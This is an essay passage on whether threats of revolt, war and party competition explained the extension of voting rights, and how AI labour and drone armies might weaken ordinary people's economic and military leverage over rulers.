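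George Orwell argued in his 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb* that governments become despotic when the best weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. He feared that the atomic bomb, which only a few states could afford, would take away people's power to revolt. Most of his examples of people who benefited from the rifle, such as the Boers, were nations resisting an empire, which is a different matter from poor men winning the vote at home.

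History does not fit the theory very well, because guns came long before democracy. A reader makes this objection in the comments under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay about how robot soldiers could threaten popular government. The reader points out that infantry with longbows, pikes and guns had clearly ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, and asks, "so then where was the democracy?" Switzerland had a little. Peasants and townsmen there beat armoured knights in the fourteenth century, and some cantons governed themselves through assemblies of armed men. In most of Europe, though, kings with gunpowder armies became stronger.

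Part of the answer may be that guns made common soldiers effective long before states could assemble large numbers of them. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that armies grew much larger when railways made it possible to move and supply them, and shrank in the late twentieth century, when weapons could hit distant targets precisely. Mass armies therefore appeared in roughly the period when most European men got the vote. But railways arrived along with factories, big cities and trade unions, so the timing alone cannot show that men got the vote because of military service.

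Russia is a harder case for the theory. Peter the Great began conscripting peasants regularly in 1705. They served for life or, later, for 25 years, and their villages remained in serfdom until 1861. Soldiers who cannot refuse orders give their families no leverage, however many of them serve. That changes when soldiers do refuse. On 3 November 1918, sailors at Kiel in northern Germany mutinied rather than sail to a hopeless last battle. The Kaiser lost power within a week, and on 12 November a new government announced equal votes for all men and women over 20.

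Mass war also changed who paid taxes. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich heavily mainly during and after wars fought with mass armies. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918. Supporters argued that a state that conscripted poor men to fight should also conscript the wealth of the rich. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised their top rates much less.

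Scheve and Stasavage found no comparable effect from extending the vote. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which the rich resist democracy because poor voters will tax them. New voters did gain in other ways. The proportion of British ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900, and Acemoglu and Robinson report that income inequality in England and Wales fell sharply after about 1871. However, the inequality figures are unreliable, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute part of the fall to growth in the number of skilled workers.

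### Riots, revolutions and reform

Rulers have sometimes said that they were giving way to a threat. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first great electoral reform, said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In Sweden, conservatives blocked full male suffrage in 1917 but accepted it after the economic crisis and mass protests of 1918, when revolutions were under way in Russia and Germany. But a politician might exaggerate a danger to win over reluctant colleagues, and historians can nearly always find some unrest before a reform.

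Defenders of the theory can also explain failed movements too easily. Between 1838 and 1848, the Chartists, a British working-class movement, collected millions of signatures on petitions for the vote for all men and held enormous meetings. Parliament rejected every petition, and in 1848 the government enrolled tens of thousands of special constables to face the Chartists. A defender can say that the Chartists were not dangerous enough, or that they were easy to repress. To test the theory, we need a measure of danger that does not depend on knowing whether reform followed.

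*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) examines a case from the English countryside. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began destroying the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The "Swing riots", named after a mythical Captain Swing, spread across much of England over the following months. In March 1831, Grey's reform bill passed its main vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301, and he called an election to get a safer majority. His party, the Whigs, supported the bill and the Tories opposed it, so the election was almost a referendum on reform.

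Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each extra riot was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats that reformers won there, after accounting for how the constituency had voted before. Reformers won 42.9 percent of seats in 1830 and 56.6 percent in 1831. By this estimate, they would have gained about 5 points less without the riots. Aidt and Franck describe this as about half of the rise, but on these figures it is closer to two-fifths.

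Riots may have been more common in places that were already turning towards reform, so Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where they began. They compared constituencies by how many days' walk they were from Sevenoaks, which no election could have changed, and got estimates up to five times as large. They also found that the riots did not "predict" the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of the riots happened. This is good evidence that the riots changed votes. It is less clear that they did so through fear, because voters might also have felt sorry for the desperate labourers they saw. But the labourers were asking for better wages and fewer machines, so a sympathetic voter had no obvious reason to respond by supporting electoral reform.

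The rioters gained nothing from the reform of 1832. It raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent, and the new voters were mostly men with some property. The Whig government had meanwhile hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. A government that fears revolution can try to win over the people who might lead it while excluding those who would do most of the fighting.

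Even in 1831, more than fear influenced how members of parliament voted on reform. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a study of their vote on the Reform Bill that March, finds that peaceful agitation, mass support for reform and the members' own political interests were also important.

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied the rest of Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used revolutions abroad to measure the threat of revolution at home. For instance, when the French overthrew their king in February 1848, they gave Danish reformers an example to follow and showed the Danish king that he could be overthrown too. In March, he made concessions to a crowd outside his palace.

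Aidt and Jensen found that in twelve western European countries, one more revolution elsewhere was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote. In a wider group of 21 countries, it raised the odds of a reform by 75 percent, which would take a 5 percent chance of reform in a given year to about 8 percent. They allowed for income, schooling, war and the growth of cities, and calculated that omitted factors would need to be at least two and a half times as important as those they included to explain away the whole effect.

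However, a revolution in Paris spreads ideas as well as fear. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the effect was stronger between countries that were near each other or spoke related languages, which fits either explanation. The article also reports a link between unrest and democratic reform in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2007, so the pattern is not limited to nineteenth-century Europe.

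Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war also encouraged reform, as the military theories imply. The 2011 version of their paper, *Workers of the World, Unite!*, reports little support for the view that countries become democratic simply by growing richer and better educated.

In 1864, three years after ending serfdom, Russia's government created elected local assemblies called zemstvos and set the number of peasant seats in each district. Paul Dower, Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Steven Nafziger (2018) compared these numbers with records of peasant unrest from the preceding years. Surprisingly, districts with more frequent unrest got fewer peasant seats.

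Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies this result for people who are always dangerous, if rulers can grant representation by degrees. Dower and colleagues returned to that idea in *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020). But they also found that what the assemblies later did for peasants did not follow the pattern the commitment argument requires. A simpler explanation may be that officials gave fewer seats to peasants they distrusted. Either way, protest can clearly reduce people's representation as well as increase it.

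### Reasons to share the vote without a threat

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that some of the rich may have wanted more people to vote. Suppose 100 rich men have the vote and the government has 100 coins to spend. A candidate can promise about 2 coins each to 51 of them, or he can promise everyone a sewer that each voter values at 1.5 coins. The 51 prefer the money, so he wins by promising it. Over many elections, each voter is among the 51 about half the time, so he averages 1 coin per election, less than the sewer is worth to him.

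If 1,000 men could vote, the same 100 coins would give a majority of 501 only about 0.2 coins each, so the candidate would do better by promising the sewer. The original 100 voters would each get 1.5 coins' worth of benefit from the sewer, instead of an average of 1 coin in money. They would therefore gain from sharing the vote, even if nobody threatened them.

Lizzeri and Persico had Victorian Britain in mind, where cholera and filthy water killed people in the growing towns and local councils began to spend heavily on public health. Their theory also explains why the elite was divided, since the opponents of reform were often men who lived on patronage and would lose by it. It explains the final stage in 1832 less well, because the House of Lords gave way only after more riots in the towns and the king's promise to create enough new lords to outvote the bill's opponents. Aidt and Jensen's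 result also holds when they control for the growth of cities, a rough measure of the need for sewers and clean water.

Others credit competition between parties. In 1866 British Conservatives helped defeat a Liberal bill to extend the vote. A year later the Conservative Benjamin Disraeli got a more radical one passed, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. He may have hoped that grateful workers would vote for him.

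Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Disraeli extended the vote in 1867 because he expected his party to gain from it. The Conservatives were strongest in the countryside, but the number of voters rose by 145 percent in the towns and only 45 percent in the counties. The party lost the 1868 election. They admit this doesn't prove that Disraeli expected to lose, but the rest of the evidence suggests that he was trying to limit his party's losses. Crowds had fought the police in Hyde Park in July 1866, and each party seems to have decided that reform was coming and that it would rather write the law itself. On this account, popular pressure brought about the reform, and party rivalry shaped its terms.

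They also reject the idea that the rich extended the vote because they came to believe in equality. Educated Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Thomas Paine for decades before most countries extended the vote, and it is hard to see why the same books should have persuaded the French and British elites so much earlier than the Swedish and German ones. This is a fair point about why rulers gave way, but it does not show that ideas were unimportant. Someone first has to think of demanding a vote, and the English rebels of 1381 did not ask for an elected parliament even when they had the king in their power.

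### Women's suffrage

Women's suffrage is the hardest case for any theory that groups win rights through threats. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, and their leader, Emmeline Pankhurst, maintained that Parliament responded only to terror. Yet nobody thought they could overthrow the state. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this and attribute women's suffrage mostly to changing values. They suggest that values could matter more here because votes for women did not move much money from the rich to the poor.

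That may underestimate the stakes. The economist Grant Miller (2008) found that when American states gave women the vote, politicians quickly spent more on public health, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent. Politicians evidently knew that women wanted different things from government than men did.

In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele argues that parties supported women's suffrage when they faced close competition and expected to win many of the new votes. She adds that a large women's movement made such a gain more believable. In France, the Radical party feared that Catholic women would vote for its religious opponents. The lower house voted for women's suffrage several times between the wars, but the Senate blocked it each time, so French women first voted in 1945. British suffragists allied with the Labour Party in 1912, which gave the governing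 Liberals a reason to worry about refusing them the vote.

Adam Przeworski (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *Conquered or Granted?*, a history of voting rules around the world. He found that poorer men mostly won the vote when unrest made it dangerous to refuse them, while women mostly received it when parties hoped to gain their support. He tested this by comparing reforms with strikes and riots after the First World War. As Aidt and Jensen point out, he relied on simple correlations so that he could include as many countries as possible, so other causes may explain part of his result.

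War may have helped as well. Daniel Hicks (2013), in *War and the Political Zeitgeist*, links the spread of women's suffrage to major wars. Many women gained the vote during or just after a major war, including in Britain and Germany in 1918 and the United States in 1920. But women in New Zealand won it in peacetime, in 1893, after nearly a quarter of them had signed a petition.

Switzerland offers the clearest example of persuasion, because male voters had to approve the change. They rejected women's suffrage in national elections by two to one in a 1959 referendum, then accepted it by almost the same margin in 1971. Men had changed their minds, even though women were no more able to threaten force than they had been twelve years earlier. By then, nearly every other country in Europe had shown them that letting women vote would not lead to disaster.

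Women did have future votes to offer politicians who had to win elections. This gave them little leverage when nobody could be sure how they would vote, and it would have given them none over a ruler who did not hold elections.

### Leverage without weapons

People can threaten a government without being able to defeat its army. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its full aim within about a year of its peak. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent.

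Their main explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members, and the average violent one had about 50,000. Old people, parents with children and cautious people can join a boycott or stay away from work. A general strike can also do a government more harm than an ambush. Large crowds are likely to include relatives and neighbours of the police and soldiers, which makes the police and soldiers less willing to fire. Hume argued that a ruler needs the good opinion of his guards, and a peaceful crowd may be better able to change that opinion than an armed one.

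The comparison probably overstates the advantage of nonviolence somewhat. People may take up arms where peaceful protest has already failed, so violent campaigns may face harsher governments from the start. The figures also exclude movements that the police crushed before they reached a thousand people. Most campaigns for rights, such as those for women's suffrage, wanted to join the political system rather than overthrow it, so the figures are an indirect guide to how such campaigns succeed.

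Nonviolent campaigns have also become much less likely to succeed. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that they succeeded about 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8 percent. The typical nonviolent campaign had also shrunk, drawing 1.3 percent of the population at its peak, down from 2.7 percent in the 1990s. Chenoweth also thinks that movements have come to rely too much on street demonstrations, which are easy to call on social media, and too little on strikes and other ways of withholding cooperation. Governments have also learned tactics from one another, such as tracking organisers online. The fall in success rates is too large to dismiss, although the figures come from a fairly small number of campaigns, some of them unfinished at the time.

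### How much threat explains

Rulers may weigh a danger and then choose reform less often than some theories imply. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, reviewed the history of democratization since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice, whether to avoid revolution, win a war or outbid a rival, could explain at most a third of cases. In about two-thirds, rulers were trying to keep power and blundered. They called elections they expected to win, started wars they lost, or ignored protests until it was too late.

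This weakens Acemoglu and Robinson's account of what rulers were thinking more than it weakens the idea that excluded groups win rights through leverage. If a ruler ignores a crowd and falls, the crowd has still forced the ruler out. But popular pressure may have had little to do with lost wars and lost elections.

The threat of unrest probably explains much of when poorer men got the vote in Europe. Evidence from England suggests that riots produced a substantial part of the majority for reform in 1831, and revolutions abroad made reform more likely elsewhere. Threat explains less about who benefited, since the farm labourers who rioted did not get the vote, and it explains little about how women gained it. Moral conviction could sometimes move a parliament that did not fear the people it was helping, as when Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807.

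Women mostly gained the vote from parliaments and electorates that already included many ordinary men. New Zealand, for example, gave all adult men the vote in 1879, before it gave women the vote. Women's suffrage is good evidence that voters and politicians will share rights with people who cannot threaten them, but much weaker evidence of what a small elite would do if it needed nobody's votes, work or military service.

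## What AI workers and soldiers do to ordinary people's leverage

Even the harshest governments have needed large numbers of people to grow food, pay taxes and carry weapons. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay from 2023, argues that this need, more than generosity, explains why industrial growth made most people richer. The title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. Machines have so far multiplied what workers produce but made nothing without them, so owners have had to share some of the gains. The essay then imagines that about 10,000 people own all the AI and robots that can replace workers. These owners could trade with one another and leave everyone else to manage without them.

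Full automation would weaken some kinds of leverage more than others, and probably not all at the same time.

### Strikes and taxes

A strike works if it costs the employer more than a settlement would. Suppose a port's dockers demand a raise that would cost it $5,000 a day, and a strike would cost it $100,000 a day in lost earnings. The port has good reason to agree. If it could replace the dockers with robots that cost $2,000 a day more than their present wages, it would have no reason to agree to a raise of more than $2,000 a day, however long they stayed out. If the robots cost less than the dockers' present wages, the threat of a strike would give the port no reason to offer any raise.

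Before that happens, some workers may gain leverage. While some essential tasks still need people, the few who do them could stop a highly automated economy by striking. American dockworkers used a similar position in October 2024, when they shut ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Their union went on to win a 62 percent pay rise over six years and limits on new automation, in a contract that expires in 2030.

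*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a worst case in which the power to strike passes from workers to the companies that supply AI. If a few American firms did most of the world's mental work, they could refuse to do it for a rival business or a whole country. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, calls this scenario a tail risk and thinks the companies would lose much of this power if advanced AI became cheap enough for anyone to run.

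People can also withhold taxes. In 1990 millions of people in Britain refused to pay the poll tax, a flat local charge on each adult, and the following year the government announced that it would scrap the tax. More often this leverage works without any protest. Kulveit and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a government funded by its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive and fairly willing to pay. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, the government would have less reason to run good schools or listen to complaints.

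*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 percent of its revenue from taxes on companies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent from oil.

Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would replace lost wages but might make the political problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Officials could threaten to stop payments to a critic or a rebellious town.

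The tax might also be hard to collect. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and pays tax on its profits, its payroll and much of what it buys. The family converts the factory to make robots, which cook, clean and grow food on the family's land. The family no longer sells anything or pays anyone, so those taxes bring in nothing. A tax on land or wealth would still raise money from the family if someone could make it pay.

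### How many people a drone army needs

Military service may have helped poor men win the vote, and drones could replace most of them as soldiers. Much as Orwell had, Noah Smith (2014) argued in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* that cheap, simple guns had given ordinary people power. Once robot armies cost less than infantry, he expected a few "Robot Lords" to rule without caring what anyone else thought. In *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, the version published by the business site Quartz, he worried more that the richest 1 percent would stop fearing everyone else than that they would stop needing them.

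Smith's history is too simple, because guns came centuries before democracy. He also credits popular opinion with eventually reforming Stalin's and Mao's regimes, but both men died in power and party leaders made the reforms. He gave a more convincing account in Asia Times' *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), where he looked back at his prediction. Guns had spread widely by the fifteenth century, but armies of hundreds of thousands appeared only in the seventeenth, when governments could tax and borrow enough to pay for them. If drones follow the same course, their political effects will depend on how societies organise around them, and may take a long time to appear.

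*The Intelligence Curse* draws a comparison with bronze and iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have weapons made of it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, and economic inequality fell. AI weapons could concentrate power as bronze did or spread it as iron did. A reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* says the outcome depends on whether the decisive fighter turns out to be a young middle-class engineer steering a small drone by video or an executive who owns an AI model worth billions.

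So far, the war in Ukraine looks more like the engineer's war, in which a small number of skilled operators do much of the fighting. Military Times' *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) reports that in some sectors no more than 12 Ukrainian soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. One pilot can switch between three drones, sending one into a trench while the other two wait overhead. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* (June 2026), on Ukraine's drone forces, says that 2.5 percent of the country's military personnel account for 35 percent of hits on enemy targets. According to Babel's *Syrsky* (2026), Ukrainian drones killed or seriously wounded 33,988 Russians in March 2026, while artillery and other weapons killed another 1,363. These figures are hard to check, and Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate them, but most observers agree that drones now cause most of the casualties.

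Drone warfare still takes many people. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's drone forces at 101,000 personnel and says Russia wants 165,500 by the end of 2026 (Terajima, *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500*, 2026). Good pilots are scarce enough to have bargaining power. Russian commanders had been sending trained drone operators into assaults as ordinary infantry, and the defence ministry now promises student recruits that this will not happen to them (UNN, *Russia plans to double the number of drone units*, 2026).

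Ukraine adopted drones so quickly partly because it could not find enough soldiers. Its defence minister said in January that about 2 million men were evading mobilisation and 200,000 troops were absent without leave. Their refusal to serve gave the government more reason to find ways to fight without them, just as a long strike makes robots look like a better investment to employers.

Smith expects AI to remove the need for pilots as well. People steer most drones by radio, so an enemy can jam the signal, and the supply of skilled pilots limits how many drones an army can fly. A drone that chose its own targets would avoid both problems, and Ukraine has already experimented with autonomous swarms. The war is strong evidence that an army can manage with far fewer riflemen, but we can't yet tell from it whether an army could manage without people.

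### Guards who cannot refuse

Hume's sultan had to persuade his guards to obey him, but a ruler with robot guards would not. Kulveit and colleagues write that human soldiers and police can restrain a government by refusing its orders or by standing aside while others overthrow it. Rulers have long looked for guards with less sympathy for the people they control, and robots would have none unless someone built it in. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* gives the example of rulers recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they police.

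Needing many people also makes an illegal plan hard to keep secret. If each person involved has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, a plan that needs 1,000 people will almost certainly leak, while one that needs ten has about a 90 percent chance of staying secret. A reader of *The benevolence of the butcher* says that an AI army would not report such a plan.

For now, the people who build military AI can refuse too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A few hundred engineers may therefore have some of the leverage that regiments once had. But a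 government can usually find another supplier, as the Pentagon did after Google withdrew, and if AI writes its own software, there would be fewer engineers who might object.

### When the rich own nearly everything

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, revolt pays when θ, the share of income that goes to the rich, is larger than μ, the share of the economy that a revolt would destroy. AI would probably raise both. Take the country with 20 rich people, 80 poor people and an income of 1,000 coins, and suppose that AI raises the rich's share from 0.6 to 0.95:

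| | θ | μ | Each poor person has now | Each would have after a revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 coins | 7.5 coins |
| With AI, owners vulnerable | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.625 coins | 2.5 coins |
| With AI, owners secure | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.625 coins | 0.125 coins |

If μ is 0.8, a revolt would quadruple a poor person's income, compared with a 50% increase before AI. The poor would therefore be more tempted to revolt than before, even though a revolt would do twice as much damage. If μ is 0.99, the poor would lose most of the little they have by revolting, so the rich could ignore them.

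Preventing the revolt in the middle row would also cost the rich less. Before AI, they had to give up 200 of their 600 coins to leave the poor as well off as a revolt would. With AI, they would have to give up only 150 of their 950.

μ can represent both the damage a revolt does and the chance that it fails. Suppose that a successful revolt would destroy half the economy and a failed one would leave the poor with nothing. If the poor have a 40 percent chance of winning, they would get an average of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of today's income, which is the same as a μ of 0.8. A 2 percent chance would give them an average of 0.01, the same as a μ of 0.99. With θ at 0.95, the poor gain on average by revolting if their chance of winning is above 10 percent. With θ at 0.6, it would have to be above 80 percent. As owners take more of the income, they need to be much more certain of defeating a revolt.

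This calculation leaves out the fear of dying. *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that people who have reasonable material security will not risk their lives for a change that might turn out worse. If automation made the economy 20 times larger, a 5 percent share would give each poor person 12.5 coins, more than twice what they had before AI. They would still gain from a successful revolt, but they might well choose not to take part.

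AI could also make it harder for the poor to organise. Villagers who could defeat their lord first have to find out that they agree, and surveillance can prevent that. Research by Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023), which Carvalho cites, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that it helped them suppress later protests. Full automation assumes much more advanced technology than this. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that governments may find mass protests easy to ignore, while single hackers or saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. One reader doubts that they could, because AI would defend those systems too.

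### Whether robots could hold a hostile country

Another reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* objects that conquerors today can win a war but fail in the occupation that follows, because a modern economy produces little for a government its people refuse to accept. On this view, robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people to accept a government. Others reply that a ruler with robots would not need the people's economy, only the mines, power stations and factories that produce more robots.

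The first reader answers that insurgents can attack those as well. In his view, no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace everyone nearby. A third reader notes that the two sides largely agree about how such a conflict would work but disagree about how willing the ruler would be to do that.

Suppose local people can destroy $30 million of a ruler's output each year. He would pay them up to $30 million a year to stop, so they have leverage even if they do no work and pay no taxes. But if he could drive them out for the equivalent of $10 million a year, counting both the expense and his own reluctance, he would not pay them more than $10 million. Robots would reduce the expense and the number of other people whose reluctance he had to overcome.

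In February 1944 the Soviet Union used roughly 100,000 troops to deport nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush to Central Asia in about a week. Tens of thousands of the deportees died over the next few years. The troops carried out their orders, so soldiers' ability to refuse protects people less than the most famous refusals suggest. Still, needing 100,000 willing men must have stopped some rulers from attempting similar operations.

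The debate also covers wars in which the attacker wants only to destroy an enemy's missiles or factories, not occupy the country. These wars are a poor guide to rule at home, because a government has to keep ruling the place where it fights. If protesters refuse to give in, it must make concessions or fight something like an occupation on its own streets. The first reader guesses that governments lose such fights between 5 and 20 percent of the time, but gives no source. He also expects bargaining to be common, since people who can wreck a mine and a ruler who can shoot them would usually both do better by making a deal. He is probably right as long as people can do serious damage, but if AI made sabotage nearly impossible, the ruler would have little reason to bargain.

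### Countries that live on oil

Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, already need little tax or work from their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that governments and companies that get their income from AI will face the same incentives and neglect their people. It predicts a stronger effect with AI, because oil runs out and people still have to pump it.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross's best-known case that it does, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Ross suggested that oil income let rulers keep taxes low, spend generously on patronage and pay for strong security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that such countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed countries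 over time, some back to 1800, and found that a country generally did not become less democratic when its resource income rose.

Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. They found that oil did hold back democracy after about 1980. This is plausible, but it means the evidence for the effect covers only a few decades. The research better supports the claim that oil helps dictators survive than the claim that it destroys established democracies. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom *The Intelligence Curse* cites, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

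Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. A commenter on the LessWrong edition of *The Intelligence Curse* doubts that good institutions alone explain Norway's success. The country also never stopped needing its people. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue, and Norwegians still pay taxes, staff the army and do nearly all the other work. Norway is therefore evidence that a democracy can handle a windfall, but only weak evidence about how a democracy would treat citizens it no longer needed.

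Dictatorships with similar oil income have treated their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, and both later received slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money.

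Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he faced a Marxist-led rebellion in the south, and he spent heavily on services to win people over. Most of the other Gulf monarchies also built welfare states in response to threats. If this explanation is right, the Gulf monarchies give us less reason to hope that rulers with AI would share their wealth. The Gulf rulers shared theirs with people who could endanger them, and a ruler with robot guards might behave more like the president of Equatorial Guinea.

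The Gulf also provides evidence that a government may look after citizens whose work it does not need, and treat them better than the foreigners whose work it relies on. In Qatar, citizens make up roughly a tenth of the population, and foreigners do almost all the work in private business. Yet the citizens receive free health care, subsidies and well-paid government jobs, while the foreigners get modest wages and no route to power. The state can deport a foreigner and hire another, but the ruling family has to live among the citizens and regards them as its own people.

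Citizens of the Gulf states have little say in government. Kuwait has had the strongest elected parliament in the region, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their welfare benefits. They could have a comfortable income for generations and still lack the political influence to protect it.

### Whether votes and payments would last

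If voters still controlled the government, they would not need the owners of AI to be generous. A commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* points out that states collect taxes by threatening force, and that citizens of a democracy choose who runs the state. He doubts that American democracy survives mainly because workers earn 60 percent of national income. He expects a democracy whose citizens do no work to be more stable than past monarchies, because it has a better way of deciding who rules next. AI might strengthen elected governments, since machines that reliably follow the chain of command would obey the officials the law puts in charge.

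The essay replies that institutions might survive for a while out of inertia, but then the people in power would gradually discover that they could get away with things that used to have consequences.

Pensioners are good evidence for the commenter's view. Ruth and Daniel Hallam, the invented couple with the $18,000 pension, cannot strike, and no army wants them. Yet rich democracies spend more on pensions than on almost anything else, and politicians are afraid to cut them. Votes alone seem to protect the old a great deal, but the old also have working children who would otherwise have to support them, and most younger voters expect to be old one day. Under full automation, nearly everyone would be in the Hallams' position, but without a working generation to back them up.

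The samurai are a less encouraging precedent. Carvalho mentions how quickly they lost their place in Japan once conscripted peasants with modern rifles could beat them. The government began conscription in 1873. Three years later it replaced the samurai's hereditary stipends with bonds that paid most of them much less, and in 1877 its conscripts crushed a samurai rebellion. Many former samurai did well because the new state had plenty of work for officials and teachers, and none of them had a vote to defend their stipends with. Still, the state ended the stipends of a whole class within a few years of no longer needing it to fight.

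Even a small yearly risk becomes serious if nobody can undo the loss. If voters have a 1 percent chance each year of losing real control, they have about a 61 percent chance of keeping it for 50 years and a 13 percent chance of keeping it for 200. People who lost the vote in the past often won it back, as Black Southerners did in 1965 after years of marches, boycotts and court cases. People with no needed labor or military service to withhold might not be able to do the same.

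Laws that are hard to change can help protect ordinary people. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put part of the state's oil income into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The constitution stops the legislature from spending the principal but does not guarantee the dividend. After oil prices fell, the principal survived, but the governor halved the 2016 dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. A constitutional guarantee would probably have protected the dividend too, but only because the governor would obey the courts.

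Wide ownership of AI capital has the same weakness. *The benevolence of the butcher* objects that shares are only pieces of paper if a handful of people control the machines. It suggests giving every citizen part of a cryptographic key, a secret code the AI would require before accepting orders. Suppose there are a million keys and any major order needs 600,000 of them. Blocking an order would take 400,001 people acting together, so a lone holdout could not do it. Citizens would again have something to withhold, much as strikers once did. The essay expresses uncertainty about how to make such a scheme work and offers no easy way to extend it beyond one country. Officials might also pressure people to hand over their keys, or build a second set of machines that did not need them.

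*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power are feasible only before AI begins to improve very rapidly. Someone who already had overwhelming power would gain little by sharing it. The paper recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries now. There may be more time for such agreements than the paper implies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' for assuming that progress in AI continues without interruption. A war or a financial crash could interrupt it while governments still needed workers and soldiers.

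In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build AI systems that refuse illegal orders, especially systems that work for the government. This could replace some of the protection that human soldiers provide. It might work better, because robots with the same software would all refuse together, while a human mutineer can't be sure that others will join him. But legislators cannot tell by looking at a drone whom it will obey, and anyone who can retrain the software can remove the refusal. The proposal also offers no protection when the law itself is unjust. In 1898 the United States Supreme Court upheld the literacy test and poll tax that Mississippi used to keep Black citizens from voting, so a robot that refused only illegal orders would have enforced both.

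## Whether the owners of AI could keep their own position

Robots that obey whoever controls them would protect the rich only while the rich, or people friendly to them, gave the orders. People who hope to escape the underclass by buying shares in AI companies tend to overlook this. A share is a legal claim on a company's profits, and the state decides which claims its courts and officers will enforce.

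In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti predicts that machines would make workers unnecessary first, then owners, then the officials who run the state.

### From workers to owners to officials

Borretti assumes full automation, which he admits he cannot prove. In his scenario, a few people may still earn something by putting a human face on a service or taking the legal blame for a machine's mistakes, but talent no longer helps anyone rise. The state taxes the machines' output and pays benefits, so people can still buy food and pay rent. His argument would fail if people kept enough work that others needed, and he allows that an economy mixing people and AI might be more productive.

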